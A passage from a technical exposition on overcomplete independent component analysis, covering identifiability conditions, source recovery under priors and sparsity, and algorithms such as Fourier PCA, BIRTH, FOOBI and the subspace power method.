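Cumulants are derivatives of log φₓ at t = 0, and a derivative that vanishes there is usually non-zero elsewhere. At any t near zero, the matrix of second derivatives of log φₓ is

H(t) = Σ ψⱼ″(aⱼ·t) aⱼaⱼᵀ.

At zero, the Hessian of the log characteristic function of the mixtures is minus their covariance matrix. At other points, it is a weighted sum of the same rank-one matrices, but the weights can differ. For a Gaussian source of variance one, ψ″ is −1 everywhere. For the three-valued source, it is also −1 at zero but about −0.60 at 1, so evaluating ψ″ away from zero distinguishes the two sources.

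Second derivatives determine all the columns of A if the sources have finite variances, at most one source is Gaussian, and A meets Wang and Seigal's condition. This holds regardless of which higher cumulants vanish. Suppose that some fixed combination of the weights ψⱼ″(aⱼ·t) were zero at every t. By taking differences, as in the earlier proofs, we could show that each ψⱼ″ in the combination is a polynomial, which would make its source Gaussian. Since at most one source is Gaussian, no such combination exists. The matrices H(t) at enough points therefore span the same space as all the aⱼaⱼᵀ, which is the span in Wang and Seigal's condition.

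Podosinnikova, Perry and colleagues (2019), in *Overcomplete Independent Component Analysis via SDP*, use matrices of this kind, but take them from the logarithm of E[exp(t·x)]. This keeps the calculation real but requires that expectation to be finite, which excludes sources with heavy tails. Goyal, Vempala and Xiao (2014), in *Fourier PCA and Robust Tensor Decomposition*, keep the characteristic function and also use higher derivatives, which give the cumulant formula again with new weights:

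derivative tensor of order r at t = Σ ψⱼ⁽ʳ⁾(aⱼ·t) aⱼ^(⊗r).

These derivatives also reduce the order needed in two dimensions. For three sources, the third derivatives at each point give one equation for Sylvester's cubic. The weights change from point to point, so three suitably chosen points determine the cubic, even for coins, whose third cumulants are all zero. Comon and De Lathauwer describe a method of this kind for any number m of sources in two dimensions. It uses derivatives of order m, whereas a single cumulant tensor would need order 2m − 1 or higher.

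## If the mixing matrix is known, can the sources themselves be recovered?

With more sources than observed dimensions, we can know every column of A exactly and still be unable to work out which source values produced a given observation. Eriksson separates three questions about the model and gives each a name:

| Question | Name | Conditions if A is unknown | Conditions if A is known |
|---|---|---|---|
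| Do the data determine A? | identifiable | no Gaussian source and no collinear columns, or at most one Gaussian source and linearly independent columns | – |
| Do they determine each source's distribution, up to shift and scale? | unique | non-Gaussian sources whose characteristic functions are never zero, and linearly independent matrices aⱼaⱼᵀ | the same, but the sources may be Gaussian |
| Can a matrix W recover the source values from x? | separable | at most one Gaussian source and linearly independent columns | linearly independent columns |

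The conditions for separability are both necessary and sufficient, and a separable model is also unique. The other conditions are only sufficient. For instance, Wang and Seigal's theorem covers some overcomplete matrices with one Gaussian source.

If A is known and its columns are linearly independent, the sources can be recovered whatever their distributions, even if they are Gaussian. The matrix W = (AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ satisfies WA = I, so Wx = s. For complex-valued signals, Gaussian sources can be separable even when A is unknown. For sources with mean zero, Eriksson and Koivunen show that this requires A to have linearly independent columns and no two Gaussian sources to have the same value of |E[s²]|/E[|s|²].

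### Why no matrix can undo an overcomplete mixture

When m exceeds n, there is a non-zero vector v with Av = 0. Adding any multiple of v to the sources leaves the observation unchanged, so infinitely many source vectors fit each x.

Take the columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) again, for which v = (−1, −1, 1). If x = (2, 2), the solutions are

s = (2 − t, 2 − t, t)

for every real t. They include (2, 2, 0), (1, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 2). A separating matrix W would have to make WA an invertible m-by-m matrix, but the rank of WA cannot exceed n.

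Some individual sources can be determined even when the full source vector cannot. If the j-th entry of every null vector is zero, the observation determines sⱼ. For example, with the columns (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the fourth source is the third observed coordinate. For generic columns there are no such exceptions, because any n of the columns other than the j-th span the whole space.

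We can also calculate how well a linear estimate does on average. For uncorrelated sources of unit variance and a matrix A of rank n, the best one is

ŝ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹x.

Substituting x = As gives ŝ = Ps, where P is the projection onto the n-dimensional space perpendicular to the null space of A. The j-th diagonal entry of P is the share of sⱼ's variance that the estimate explains. These entries add up to n, so the average share across the m sources is n/m. That is two thirds in the example and a tenth if there are ten times as many sources as dimensions. A linear estimate can explain more of the variance when the sources are correlated. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) studies this effect for features in neural networks.

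### Recovering the distributions

The same three columns give x₁ = s₁ + s₃ and x₂ = s₂ + s₃, which we can read as two noisy measurements of s₃. Kotlarski's lemma of 1967, as *Kotlarski's lemma for dyadic models* (2025) presents it, covers this case. If s₁ has mean zero and the sources' characteristic functions are never zero, the distribution of x determines the distributions of all three sources.

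When the sources have means, the proof is short. The characteristic function of x at (u, v) is φ₁(u)φ₂(v)φ₃(u + v). Differentiating its logarithm with respect to u at u = 0 gives

i E[s₁] + ψ₃′(v),

where ψ₃ = log φ₃. The first term is zero, so integrating the rest from 0 gives ψ₃. Dividing φ₃ out of the joint characteristic function then gives φ₁ and φ₂. The lemma has to fix one mean because of the null space: adding 1 to s₁ and s₂ and subtracting 1 from s₃ does not change x.

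The division fails wherever a characteristic function is zero, and sometimes the information there is lost. Eriksson adapts an example in which φ₁(t) and φ₂(t) are both 1 − |t| for |t| ≤ 1 and zero beyond. The characteristic function of x is then zero unless |u| and |v| are both below 1, so only the values of φ₃(t) for |t| < 2 affect the data. Two different distributions for s₃ have characteristic functions that agree on that interval. One has the density sin²(s)/(πs²). Under the other, s₃ is zero with probability 1/2 and otherwise an odd multiple of π/2. Even with A known and unlimited data, we could not tell whether s₃ is continuous or discrete.

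Isolated zeros are less harmful. *Kotlarski's lemma for dyadic models* cites an extension by Evdokimov and White (2012), which requires only that φ₁ and its derivative are never zero at the same point and that the zeros of φ₂ are isolated. Fair coins meet this condition because their characteristic function, cos t, has isolated zeros and its derivative, −sin t, is nonzero at each of them.

With more sources, Gaussian parts can move from one source to another without changing x, as in the earlier example with four columns. If no source has a Gaussian part, this cannot happen, and the matrices aⱼaⱼᵀ no longer need to be linearly independent. One of Eriksson's conditions then requires only that the third-order tensors aⱼ^(⊗3) are linearly independent and, as before, that the characteristic functions are never zero. For generic columns in ten dimensions, this raises the limit from 55 sources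 to 220. Third powers matter because the characteristic functions of two sources can differ by a factor of exp(it³), even though no random variable has exp(it³) as its characteristic function.

Eriksson also states a version that replaces the Gaussian-free condition with finite variances, but its proof assumes the source variances are known. When they are unknown, the example with four columns is a counterexample.

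### What a prior adds

If we know or assume the source distributions, we can use them as a prior to judge which of the possible source vectors are most plausible. By Bayes' rule, the posterior density is the prior density restricted to the solutions of As = x and rescaled to integrate to one.

If each source has the Laplace density ½exp(−|s|), the joint density is proportional to exp(−(|s₁| + |s₂| + |s₃|)), so the most probable solution has the smallest sum of absolute values. (Sparse coding uses the same sum as part of a training objective.) For x = (2, 2), the sum is 2|2 − t| + |t|, which is smallest at t = 2. The most probable solution is therefore (0, 0, 2), with a sum of 2, compared with 4 for (2, 2, 0). Under a Gaussian prior, the most probable solution instead minimises the sum of squares, which gives (2/3, 2/3, 4/3), the same answer as the linear estimate.

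But the most probable solution need not be close to the true sources. The posterior density of s₃ = t rises like exp(t) between 0 and 2 and falls like exp(−3t) beyond 2. Its mean is about 1.53, and the central 90 per cent of the probability lies between 0.12 and 2.56. A Laplace variable is exactly zero with probability zero, so the solution (0, 0, 2), which has two zeros, has probability zero of being correct.

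In this example, s₃ could plausibly be 0.5 or 2.5 even though the prior is exactly right. Eriksson suggests that uniqueness essentially amounts to separability for overcomplete mixtures, because known distributions allow this kind of reconstruction, but this overstates how well the sources can be recovered.

Restricting the possible values can help much more. If the three sources can only be 0 or 1, x = (2, 2) can only come from (1, 1, 1). Of the seven possible observations, only x = (1, 1) is ambiguous, since both (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) produce it. If each source is independently 1 with probability p, the odds are (1 − p) to p in favour of (0, 0, 1). For p = 0.1 the odds are nine to one, and for p = 1/2 the two are equally likely.

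Changing the third column to (1, 1.1) would remove this ambiguity, because the two explanations would then produce (1, 1) and (1, 1.1). For generic columns, all 2ᵐ combinations of zeros and ones give different observations, so a non-linear rule can recover every source even though no matrix W can. But with many sources, the observations lie close together, and a little noise is enough to make one look like another.

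*Identification of Unobservables in Observations* (2022) gives a similar example, with x₁ = s₁ + s₃ and x₂ = s₂ + s₃, where s₃ is 0 or 1 and s₁ is −1 or 2. The four possible values of x₁ are −1, 0, 2 and 3, and each corresponds to only one value of s₃. We don't need to know the possible values of s₁ beforehand, because among samples with the same x₁, s₃ is constant and s₂ averages to zero, so the average of x₂ is s₃. If s₁ were −1 or 0 instead, x₁ = 0 could come from either value of s₃, and the method would fail.

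### Exact recovery when few sources are active

Sources that can take any real value can be recovered exactly if most of them are zero in each sample. *Exact reconstruction of gene regulatory networks using compressive sensing* states the basic condition: if at most k sources are active (non-zero) at once and every set of 2k columns of A is linearly independent, x determines s. This holds because the difference between two solutions with at most k active sources each has at most 2k non-zero entries and lies in the null space of A, so it must be zero.

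In the example, every two columns are linearly independent, so the sources can always be recovered if we know that at most one is active. For instance, x = (2, 2) can then only come from (0, 0, 2). With two active sources, recovery can fail, since x = (2, 1) could come from (2, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) or (0, −1, 2).

Finding the solution with the fewest active sources is NP-hard in general. Minimising the sum of absolute values is much easier, and it gives the same solution if the columns are far enough from collinear. To measure this, let the coherence μ be the largest value of

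|aⱼ·aₗ| / (‖aⱼ‖ ‖aₗ‖)

over all pairs of different columns. Elad's theorem, which *Multiple Suboptimal Solutions for Prediction Rules in Gene Expression Data* applies to choosing a small set of genes, guarantees that a solution with k active sources is the sparsest possible if

k < (1 + 1/μ)/2.

*Double-Layer Compressive Sensing Based Efficient DOA Estimation in WSAN* adds that minimising the sum of absolute values finds this solution under the same condition. For this result, we must first rescale the columns to equal length, because a short column otherwise needs a large source value, which the minimisation penalises.

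A short argument proves both results for columns of length one. Let v be a non-zero vector with Av = 0, and let S be the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Multiplying Av = 0 by aⱼᵀ gives |vⱼ| ≤ μ(S − |vⱼ|), so no entry of v can exceed μS/(1 + μ) in absolute value. If k satisfies the condition, any k entries of v therefore account for less than half of S. When v is added to a solution with k active sources, the changes to the active entries reduce the sum of absolute values by less than S/2, if at all, while the changes to the entries that were zero increase it by more than S/2. The original solution therefore has a smaller sum than any other solution. The same would be true of a second solution with k or fewer active sources, so no second one can exist.

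In the example, μ is 1/√2 and the bound is about 1.21, which allows one active source. In larger problems, the number of columns limits how small μ can be. *Deterministic Sensing Matrices in Compressive Sensing* gives the Welch bound, which in the notation used here is

μ ≥ √((m − n)/(n(m − 1))).

With 768 dimensions, the width of GPT-2 Small, and ten times as many columns, μ is at least 0.034, so Elad's condition can cover at most 15 active sources. If the columns are generic, the linear independence condition allows up to 384, but it doesn't guarantee that minimising the sum of absolute values will find them. Coherence is pessimistic because it depends only on the worst pair of columns. For suitable matrices, *Exact reconstruction of gene regulatory networks using compressive sensing* reports that the number of dimensions the minimisation needs grows only in proportion to k log m.

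All these guarantees assume noiseless observations and sources that are exactly zero when inactive. If many sources are small but nonzero, as with the Laplace prior, the posterior over the sources stays spread out.

Collecting more samples does not narrow the range of possible source values for a given sample. More data can improve the estimates of A and of the source distributions, but each new sample adds m unknown source values and only n equations. In the Laplace example, even if we knew the direction (1, 1) exactly, we couldn't tell whether s₃ was 0.5 or 2.5 when x was (2, 2). This doesn't matter for some purposes, such as causal inference, where, as Wang and Seigal point out, the sources are only noise. But finding how strongly a particular source was present in a particular sample requires the source values as well as the columns of A.

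## Which algorithms recover an overcomplete mixing matrix?

Decomposing an arbitrary tensor into rank-one terms is NP-hard, so a fast algorithm for recovering A has to rely on a special property of its columns aⱼ. In a square mixture, whitening provides one by making the columns orthogonal. With more sources than dimensions, the columns can't all be orthogonal, so overcomplete methods rely on weaker properties, mostly of the matrices aⱼaⱼᵀ.

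### Square mixtures

For whitened data, tensor power iteration starts from a random unit vector w and multiplies the cumulant tensor by w along all but one of its r indices. By the cumulant formula, this gives

w⁺ = κᵣ(s₁)(a₁·w)^(r−1) a₁ + … + κᵣ(sₙ)(aₙ·w)^(r−1) aₙ,

which the algorithm rescales to length one before the next step. At order four, this is the FastICA step for kurtosis. The column with the largest |κ₄(sⱼ)|(aⱼ·w)² at the start wins. The algorithm then subtracts that column's term from the tensor and looks for the next one.

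Other methods adjust all the columns together. Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Globally Convergent Jacobi-Type Algorithms for Robust Approximate Diagonalization of Higher-Order Cumulant Tensors*, look for the rotation that maximises the sum of the outputs' absolute cumulants, turning two coordinates at a time. Using absolute values allows the sources' cumulants to have different signs, and gives a source with a very large cumulant less influence than it would have in a sum of squares. But the sum has a kink wherever an output's cumulant is zero, which complicates convergence proofs, so Li and colleagues add a step that keeps these cumulants away from zero. They prove that the algorithm converges to a single rotation from any start where no output has a zero cumulant, but not that this rotation is the best one. Its average error was lower than that of FastICA and two other methods in every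 simulated setting.

None of this carries over to overcomplete mixtures, because at most n directions can be mutually orthogonal in n dimensions. Whitening still makes AAᵀ the identity, but this makes only the rows of A orthonormal. Suppose the sources are three fair coins and the columns are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Whitening turns these columns into three vectors of equal length whose lines are 60 degrees apart. The sum of (aⱼ·w)⁴ is then the same for every unit vector w, so the order-four update always returns −w and power iteration never leaves the line it starts on. With less symmetric columns the iteration does move, but it may not converge to the direction of a column. If a₁ is scaled to length one, a step from w = a₁ gives κ₄(s₁)a₁ plus a term κ₄(sⱼ)(aⱼ·a₁)³aⱼ for every other source, and this total usually points in a slightly different direction from a₁.

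### Two matrices with the same columns

Simultaneous diagonalisation doesn't need orthogonal columns. It is often named after Robert Jennrich, though Goyal and colleagues credit it essentially to Leurgans and co-authors. The same calculation showed why third cumulants can determine A. Contracting the tensor with two different vectors, t and u, gives matrices M(t) and M(u) with different weights on the same aⱼaⱼᵀ.

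Suppose that two sources with third cumulants of 1 enter along (1, 0) and (1, 1). Contracting κ₃(x) with t = (1, 0) gives both columns a weight of 1, and contracting it with u = (1, 1) gives them weights of 1 and 2. In the matrices below, semicolons separate the rows:

M(t) = [2, 1; 1, 1]
M(u) = [3, 2; 2, 2]
M(u)M(t)⁻¹ = [1, 1; 0, 2].

The last matrix has eigenvalues 1 and 2, with eigenvectors (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are the two columns of the mixing matrix. We found them without whitening, and they are 45 degrees apart.

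The product M(u)M(t)⁻¹ is usually not symmetric, so its eigenvectors can be very sensitive to errors in the estimated cumulants, especially if two eigenvalues are close. Whitening helps here when the mixture is square. Vempala and Xiao (2014), in *Max vs Min*, contract a whitened order-four tensor twice with the same random vector u, which gives the symmetric matrix

Σ κ₄(sⱼ)(aⱼ·u)² aⱼaⱼᵀ.

Its eigenvectors are the columns. With many sources, some eigenvalues are still close together, but the largest gap between neighbouring eigenvalues is much wider than the smallest. To avoid having to resolve small gaps, the algorithm splits the eigenvectors into two groups at the largest gap, projects the data onto the span of each group, and starts again within each span with a new random vector.

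### Flattening

Both versions of the method run out of eigenvectors when m exceeds n, and the remedy is to use bigger matrices. An order-four tensor has n² combinations of its first two indices and n² of its last two, so we can lay it out as an n²-by-n² matrix F. If gⱼ is the list of the entries of aⱼaⱼᵀ, the cumulant formula becomes

F = κ₄(s₁) g₁g₁ᵀ + … + κ₄(sₘ) gₘgₘᵀ.

The vectors gⱼ can be linearly independent for as many as n(n+1)/2 sources. For three sources in the plane, the columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) become (1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1) after we drop the repeated entry, so the mixture is in effect square again.

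But F alone leaves a rotation undetermined, just as a covariance matrix does. This assumes that all the kurtoses are positive and that each gⱼ is scaled by the square root of its kurtosis. We can find the right rotation either by finding a second matrix with different weights on the same gⱼgⱼᵀ, or by using the fact that each gⱼ is a flattened rank-one matrix, which most rotated vectors are not.

Fifth-order cumulants can supply the second matrix. In the example for Sylvester's method, the three sources in the plane had fifth cumulants of 1. Contracting the order-five tensor with (1, 1) gives an order-four tensor in which the columns have weights 1, 1 and 2. Contracting it with (1, 2) gives weights 1, 2 and 3. After flattening, the two matrices are

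If M(t) = [3, 2, 2; 2, 2, 2; 2, 2, 3] and M(u) = [4, 3, 3; 3, 3, 3; 3, 3, 5], then M(u)M(t)⁻¹ = [1, 0.5, 0; 0, 1.5, 0; 0, −0.5, 2].

The eigenvalues are 1, 2 and 1.5, with eigenvectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1). Writing the last eigenvector as a symmetric 2-by-2 matrix gives a matrix of ones, which is aaᵀ for a = (1, 1). The eigenvectors give all three columns of the mixing matrix, although there are only two observed dimensions.

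This would fail for coins, whose fifth cumulants are zero.

### Fourier PCA

Goyal and colleagues avoid dependence on a particular cumulant by taking both matrices from derivatives of log φₓ away from zero. Their algorithm, Fourier PCA, has five steps:

1. Draw two points t and u at random from a Gaussian with small variance.
2. Choose an even order d and estimate the order-d derivative tensors of log φₓ at t and at u. Both are sums of the same terms aⱼ^(⊗d), with weights ψⱼ⁽ᵈ⁾(aⱼ·t) in one and ψⱼ⁽ᵈ⁾(aⱼ·u) in the other.
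3. Flatten the tensors into square matrices M(t) and M(u) with n^(d/2) rows.
4. Restrict both matrices to the span of the m leading singular vectors of M(t), where M(u) has an inverse, and compute the eigenvectors of M(t)M(u)⁻¹ there.
5. Each eigenvector is a flattened aⱼ^(⊗d/2), up to a complex factor. Remove the factor, fold the vector back into a tensor, and take aⱼ from the nearest rank-one tensor.

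For a whitened square mixture, d = 2 is enough, and the method needs only one point u. The second-derivative matrix at u is then minus the covariance matrix of the data after each sample x is weighted by exp(iu·x), a complex number. The algorithm is therefore PCA on reweighted data, hence its name. Reweighting helps because it can give the sources different variances, which lets PCA separate them. For example, a coin has ψ″(t) = −1/cos²t, so at a point u where a₁·u = 0.5 and a₂·u = 1, reweighting changes the variances of two coins from 1 each to about 1.30 and 3.43.

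The eigenvectors are unique only if the ratios ψⱼ⁽ᵈ⁾(aⱼ·t)/ψⱼ⁽ᵈ⁾(aⱼ·u) all differ, which is why the points are random. The points must also be neither too close to zero nor too far from it. Near zero, both weights of a source approach the same multiple of its d-th cumulant, so the ratios for all sources with a non-zero d-th cumulant approach 1. Far from zero, the proof's bounds on the weights no longer hold.

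The method's nondegeneracy condition requires the tensors aⱼ^(⊗d/2) to be linearly independent. When d = 4, these tensors are the matrices aⱼaⱼᵀ, so generic columns in ten dimensions satisfy the condition for up to 55 sources. When d = 6, they satisfy it for up to 220. The condition is easy to check for a given matrix, and any matrix without collinear columns meets it for some d. For instance, the columns (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1) violate it at d = 4 but satisfy it at d = 6.

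Each source must also have a non-zero cumulant of some order above d, up to a limit k. If all its cumulants beyond order d were zero, its d-th derivative would be the same at every point and its ratio would be 1. A non-Gaussian source with moments of every order always has such a cumulant, though k may have to be large. (For coins and d = 4, the sixth cumulant will do.)

Under these conditions and bounds on the moments, Goyal and colleagues prove that the algorithm recovers every column to within any chosen error ε, up to sign, with probability at least 3/4. Repeating the run and combining the answers can raise this probability as close to 1 as desired. For fixed k, the running time and the number of samples grow polynomially with the number of sources, with 1/ε and with 1/σ, where σ is the smallest singular value of the matrix whose columns are the flattened aⱼ^(⊗d/2). The theorem covers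 every matrix that meets the condition, but if a matrix barely meets it, σ is tiny and the algorithm needs far more time and samples. When d = 4, adding a little random noise to the entries of any matrix with n(n−1)/2 columns makes σ reasonably large with high probability.

It was the first algorithm for overcomplete ICA with a polynomial guarantee for finite samples, but the exponents grow with k, so the guarantee is mainly of theoretical interest.

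Gaussian noise with any covariance does not change the exact derivative tensors for d ≥ 4, so the algorithm needs no modification. The noise still makes the tensors harder to estimate.

### BIRTH

A decade earlier, signal-processing researchers had found a way to get the extra matrices from cumulants of a single order. *Blind Identification of Overcomplete MixturEs of sources (BIOME)* (Albera, Ferréol and colleagues, 2004) describes a family of methods for even orders from four upwards. The sixth-order method is called BIRTH.

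BIRTH flattens the order-six cumulant tensor into an n³-by-n³ matrix, in which each source contributes the flattened aⱼ^(⊗3). A square root of this matrix gives these vectors up to scale and an unknown rotation V. BIRTH cuts the square root into n blocks of n² rows each. All the blocks contain the same flattened aⱼaⱼᵀ, but in the k-th block each one is multiplied by the k-th coordinate of its column. Multiplying the pseudo-inverse of block k by block l therefore gives

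V Dₖ⁻¹Dₗ Vᵀ,

where Dₖ is the diagonal matrix of the k-th coordinates of the columns. The eigenvectors of this product are the columns of V. In practice the products for different pairs of blocks don't share exactly the same eigenvectors, because the cumulants are estimates, so BIRTH looks for the V that comes closest to diagonalising all of them.

Like Fourier PCA with d = 4, BIRTH needs the matrices aⱼaⱼᵀ to be linearly independent. It also requires that no column contains a zero and that the sources' sixth cumulants are non-zero and all have the same sign. Fourier PCA can handle a mixture of a fair coin, whose sixth cumulant is 16, and the three-valued source with zero kurtosis, whose sixth cumulant is −6, but BIRTH cannot because the signs differ.

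Albera and colleagues tested the method on seven simulated radio signals, the most that their array of three antennas allows. This limit is higher than it would be for real-valued signals, because radio signals are complex-valued. They compared four variants, which differ in how they extract aⱼ from the estimate of aⱼ^(⊗3). With 600 samples and weak noise, the best variant recovered every column to within about 13 degrees. Albera, Comon and colleagues, in *Blind Identification of Underdetermined Mixtures Based on the Hexacovariance*, added a variant that needs less computation and was almost as accurate as the best of the earlier ones.

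### FOOBI

FOOBI (Fourth-Order-Only Blind Identification) uses the other way of finding the rotation, so it needs only the order-four cumulants. Jean-François Cardoso introduced the idea in 1991, and De Lathauwer, Castaing and Cardoso turned it into two algorithms in *Fourth-Order Cumulant-Based Blind Identification of Underdetermined Mixtures* (2007).

When all the kurtoses are positive, FOOBI computes the eigenvectors of F that have non-zero eigenvalues, scales each by the square root of its eigenvalue, and reshapes the results into n-by-n matrices H₁, …, Hₘ. These span the same space as the matrices aⱼaⱼᵀ. FOOBI then looks for coefficients c₁, …, cₘ that make c₁H₁ + … + cₘHₘ a rank-one matrix.

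A matrix has rank at most one exactly when all its 2-by-2 minors are zero. Each minor is a quadratic polynomial in the coefficients, and systems of quadratic equations are hard to solve in general. FOOBI therefore makes the equations linear by replacing each product cₖcₗ with a separate unknown, the entry Cₖₗ of a symmetric matrix C. Each column of A gives one solution, C = ccᵀ, where c holds that column's coefficients. These m coefficient vectors are the columns of the missing rotation, so they are orthogonal. If every solution is a linear combination of these m matrices, the solutions share the same eigenvectors, and diagonalising them together gives the rotation.

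Replacing products with free unknowns discards information, which limits the number of sources. A symmetric n-by-n matrix has n²(n²−1)/12 linearly independent 2-by-2 minors, and for m sources the equations must eliminate m(m−1)/2 unwanted dimensions. In ten dimensions there are 825 minors, enough for at most 41 sources. De Lathauwer and colleagues conjecture that this count is the only limit for generic real columns. They have a proof for complex data, where ten dimensions allow 64 sources.

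Their other algorithm, FOOBI-2, estimates all the columns of the rotation together and uses their orthogonality, so it loses less. It allows up to n(n+1)/2 sources if the order-four decomposition is unique and the kurtoses have the same sign. FOOBI can handle kurtoses of mixed sign if it drops the assumption that the coefficient vectors are orthogonal.

In a simulation with four antennas, five sources and up to 5,000 samples, the two algorithms were equally accurate. Both were more accurate than BIRTH, which took about 40 times as long, mostly to estimate the sixth-order cumulants. BIRTH did better only when two columns were almost collinear, because higher powers of the columns are further apart. If two columns are 10 degrees apart, their squares aⱼaⱼᵀ are about 14 degrees apart and their third powers about 17. Neither method had a guarantee for finite samples. Goyal and colleagues point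 out that the analysis of FOOBI covers only exact cumulants.

### Other ways to find the rank-one matrices

Once we know the span of the matrices aⱼaⱼᵀ, we can recover the columns aⱼ by finding the rank-one matrices in it. Wang and Seigal's identifiability theorem shows that, for a generic n × m mixing matrix with m at most n(n−1)/2, the only rank-one matrices in the span are multiples of the aⱼaⱼᵀ. Three more families of methods search this span or something similar.

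The semidefinite method of Podosinnikova and colleagues gets the span from second derivatives at many points, so it doesn't need fourth-order statistics. It then looks for a matrix B in the span that is positive semidefinite, has trace one and maximises a linear function of its entries. The set of such matrices is convex, so gradient methods can find the maximum, whereas optimising over rank-one matrices alone is difficult. If the solution has rank one, it gives a column, which the algorithm removes before continuing. Podosinnikova and colleagues prove that the method recovers a column with high probability when the columns are random and m is below (2 − ε)n log n, for any fixed ε > 0. They conjecture that it works for m up to about n²/4, or 25 sources in ten dimensions. It cannot work for three sources in the plane, because every direction then passes the test for a column.

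Joe Kileel and João Pereira introduced the subspace power method in 2019. At order four, it takes the span from the flattened cumulant tensor and maximises

f(v) = ‖P(vvᵀ)‖²

over unit vectors v, where P projects a matrix onto the span. The largest possible value is 1, and f(v) reaches it only when vvᵀ lies in the span, which for generic columns and m ≤ n(n−1)/2 means that v is collinear with a column. Each step replaces v with P(vvᵀ)v plus a multiple of v, rescaled to length one, and the multiple keeps f from decreasing.

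This is power iteration again, with the projection in place of the cumulant tensor. Because P leaves aⱼaⱼᵀ unchanged, P(vvᵀ)v = v when v is a column of length one, so the true columns are fixed points even though they are not orthogonal. The iteration can still stop at a local maximum that is not a column, but f is then below 1, so with exact cumulants the algorithm can detect the failure and try another start. Each step takes about n²m operations. Kileel and Pereira's result on the global maxima holds for generic columns. With Timo Klock, they later showed that for random columns and somewhat fewer sources, every local maximum with f above a small threshold is close to a column.

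Sum-of-squares methods have some of the strongest guarantees but require a great deal of computation. They replace the unknown vector v with a table of numbers that stand for the averages of products of its coordinates, up to a fixed degree. These numbers must satisfy the same equations as real averages, and must give every squared polynomial within that degree a non-negative average. A semidefinite program can optimise over such tables, and simultaneous diagonalisation then extracts columns of the mixing matrix from the result.

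Tengyu Ma, Jonathan Shi and David Steurer proved in 2016 that methods of this kind run in polynomial time for two types of overcomplete tensor, even with some error in the entries. At order three, they handle up to about n^(3/2) random columns, ignoring logarithmic factors. At order four, they handle up to a constant times n² columns, after a small random perturbation of the columns. The third-order tensor of generic columns has a unique decomposition for up to about n²/6 columns. For large n, when the number of columns is between about n^(3/2) and n²/6, the tensor therefore determines the columns but the third-order guarantee does not apply.

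A polynomial-time algorithm can still be impractical. For example, a degree-eight program for 49 observed coordinates needs a semidefinite matrix with 292,825 rows. In 2019, Samuel Hopkins, Tselil Schramm and Shi replaced the semidefinite program for order four with ordinary linear algebra. Their algorithm still handles on the order of n² sources and takes time of order m²n³, apart from logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on how well conditioned the columns are.

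### One Gaussian source

For a mixture with one Gaussian source, Wang and Seigal turn their combination of order-four cumulants and covariance into an algorithm. The subspace power method finds the m − 1 non-Gaussian columns, and a search then looks for numbers l₁, …, lₘ and a vector v that minimise

‖κ₂(x) − l₁a₁a₁ᵀ − … − lₘ₋₁aₘ₋₁aₘ₋₁ᵀ − lₘvvᵀ‖,

where κ₂(x) is the covariance matrix. The search uses Powell's method, which needs no derivatives, and starts from a random point. For real data, the algorithm runs it ten times and keeps the best result.

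With exact cumulants and 1,000 random matrices of each size, the average error closely matched the theory for six to nine observed dimensions. It was small when the number of sources was below the generic limit and rose beyond it. The error was also larger when the Gaussian source had low variance, though much of this increase came from the search stopping too early. With 500,000 iterations, the results depended less on the variance.

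Wang and Seigal tested the algorithm on real images, following an earlier test by Podosinnikova and colleagues. They used the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. They converted the images to greyscale and cut the centre of each into 16 patches of 7 by 7 pixels, so each patch is an observation with 49 coordinates. They split the 800,000 patches into halves, ran the algorithm on each half with 114 sources, and displayed the columns of each estimated mixing matrix as small images. The two sets of images looked alike, and the cosine similarity between the two Gaussian columns was 0.99. The Gaussian column had larger entries at the centre of the patch than at the edges, which they interpret as more Gaussian noise at the centre.

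The agreement means the algorithm finds stable directions in these patches, and 114 sources is far below the generic limit of 1,176 for 49 dimensions. But the agreement doesn't establish that a patch is a sum of independent sources, or that one of them is Gaussian. Two large samples of the same kind of image should give similar answers even if the model is wrong, and the last step always returns a vector v, whatever the rest of the covariance looks like.

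A smaller test used measurements of 11 proteins in single cells and assumed a linear causal model in which one Gaussian disturbance affects all the proteins. The mixing matrix then has 12 columns, and the last one gives how strongly the disturbance affects each protein. Across repeated splits of the data, the estimates of this column were far more similar to each other than random vectors would be, and two proteins, praf and pmek, stood out as the most affected.

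### Comparison

The table shows how many sources each method can handle with generic real columns in ten observed dimensions, where a definite number is available. "Exact cumulants" means the analysis does not cover sampling error.

| Method | Statistics used | Sources for n = 10 | Columns covered by the analysis | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor power iteration | order 3 or 4, after whitening | 10 | any linearly independent columns | nʳ operations per step at order r |
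| Simultaneous diagonalisation | order 3 | 10 | any linearly independent columns | eigenvectors of an n-by-n matrix |
| Fourier PCA, d = 4 | fourth derivatives at two points | 55 | any columns with linearly independent aⱼaⱼᵀ, including sampling error | decomposing n²-by-n² matrices; many samples |
| BIRTH | order 6 | 55 | any columns with linearly independent aⱼaⱼᵀ and no zero entries; exact cumulants | estimating sixth-order cumulants |
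| FOOBI | order 4 | 41 (conjectured) | generic; exact cumulants | linear system with m(m+1)/2 unknowns |
| FOOBI-2 | order 4 | 55 | generic; exact cumulants | repeated rotations of m-by-m matrices |
| Semidefinite method | second derivatives at many points | 25 (conjectured) | random, for m below (2 − ε)n log n | a semidefinite program for each column |
| Subspace power method | order 4 | 45 | generic | n²m operations per step; restarts |
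| Sum of squares | order 3 or 4 | of order n^(3/2) or n² for large n | random at order 3; randomly perturbed at order 4 | very large semidefinite programs |
| Wang and Seigal | orders 2 and 4 | 45, including one Gaussian | generic; exact cumulants | subspace power method plus a search for the last column |

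## How much data does recovery need?

Even when a mixture is identifiable, two different mixing matrices may produce distributions too similar to distinguish with a realistic amount of data. This happens when the sources are nearly Gaussian, but it can also happen with clearly non-Gaussian sources if there are more sources than observed dimensions.

### Sources that are almost Gaussian

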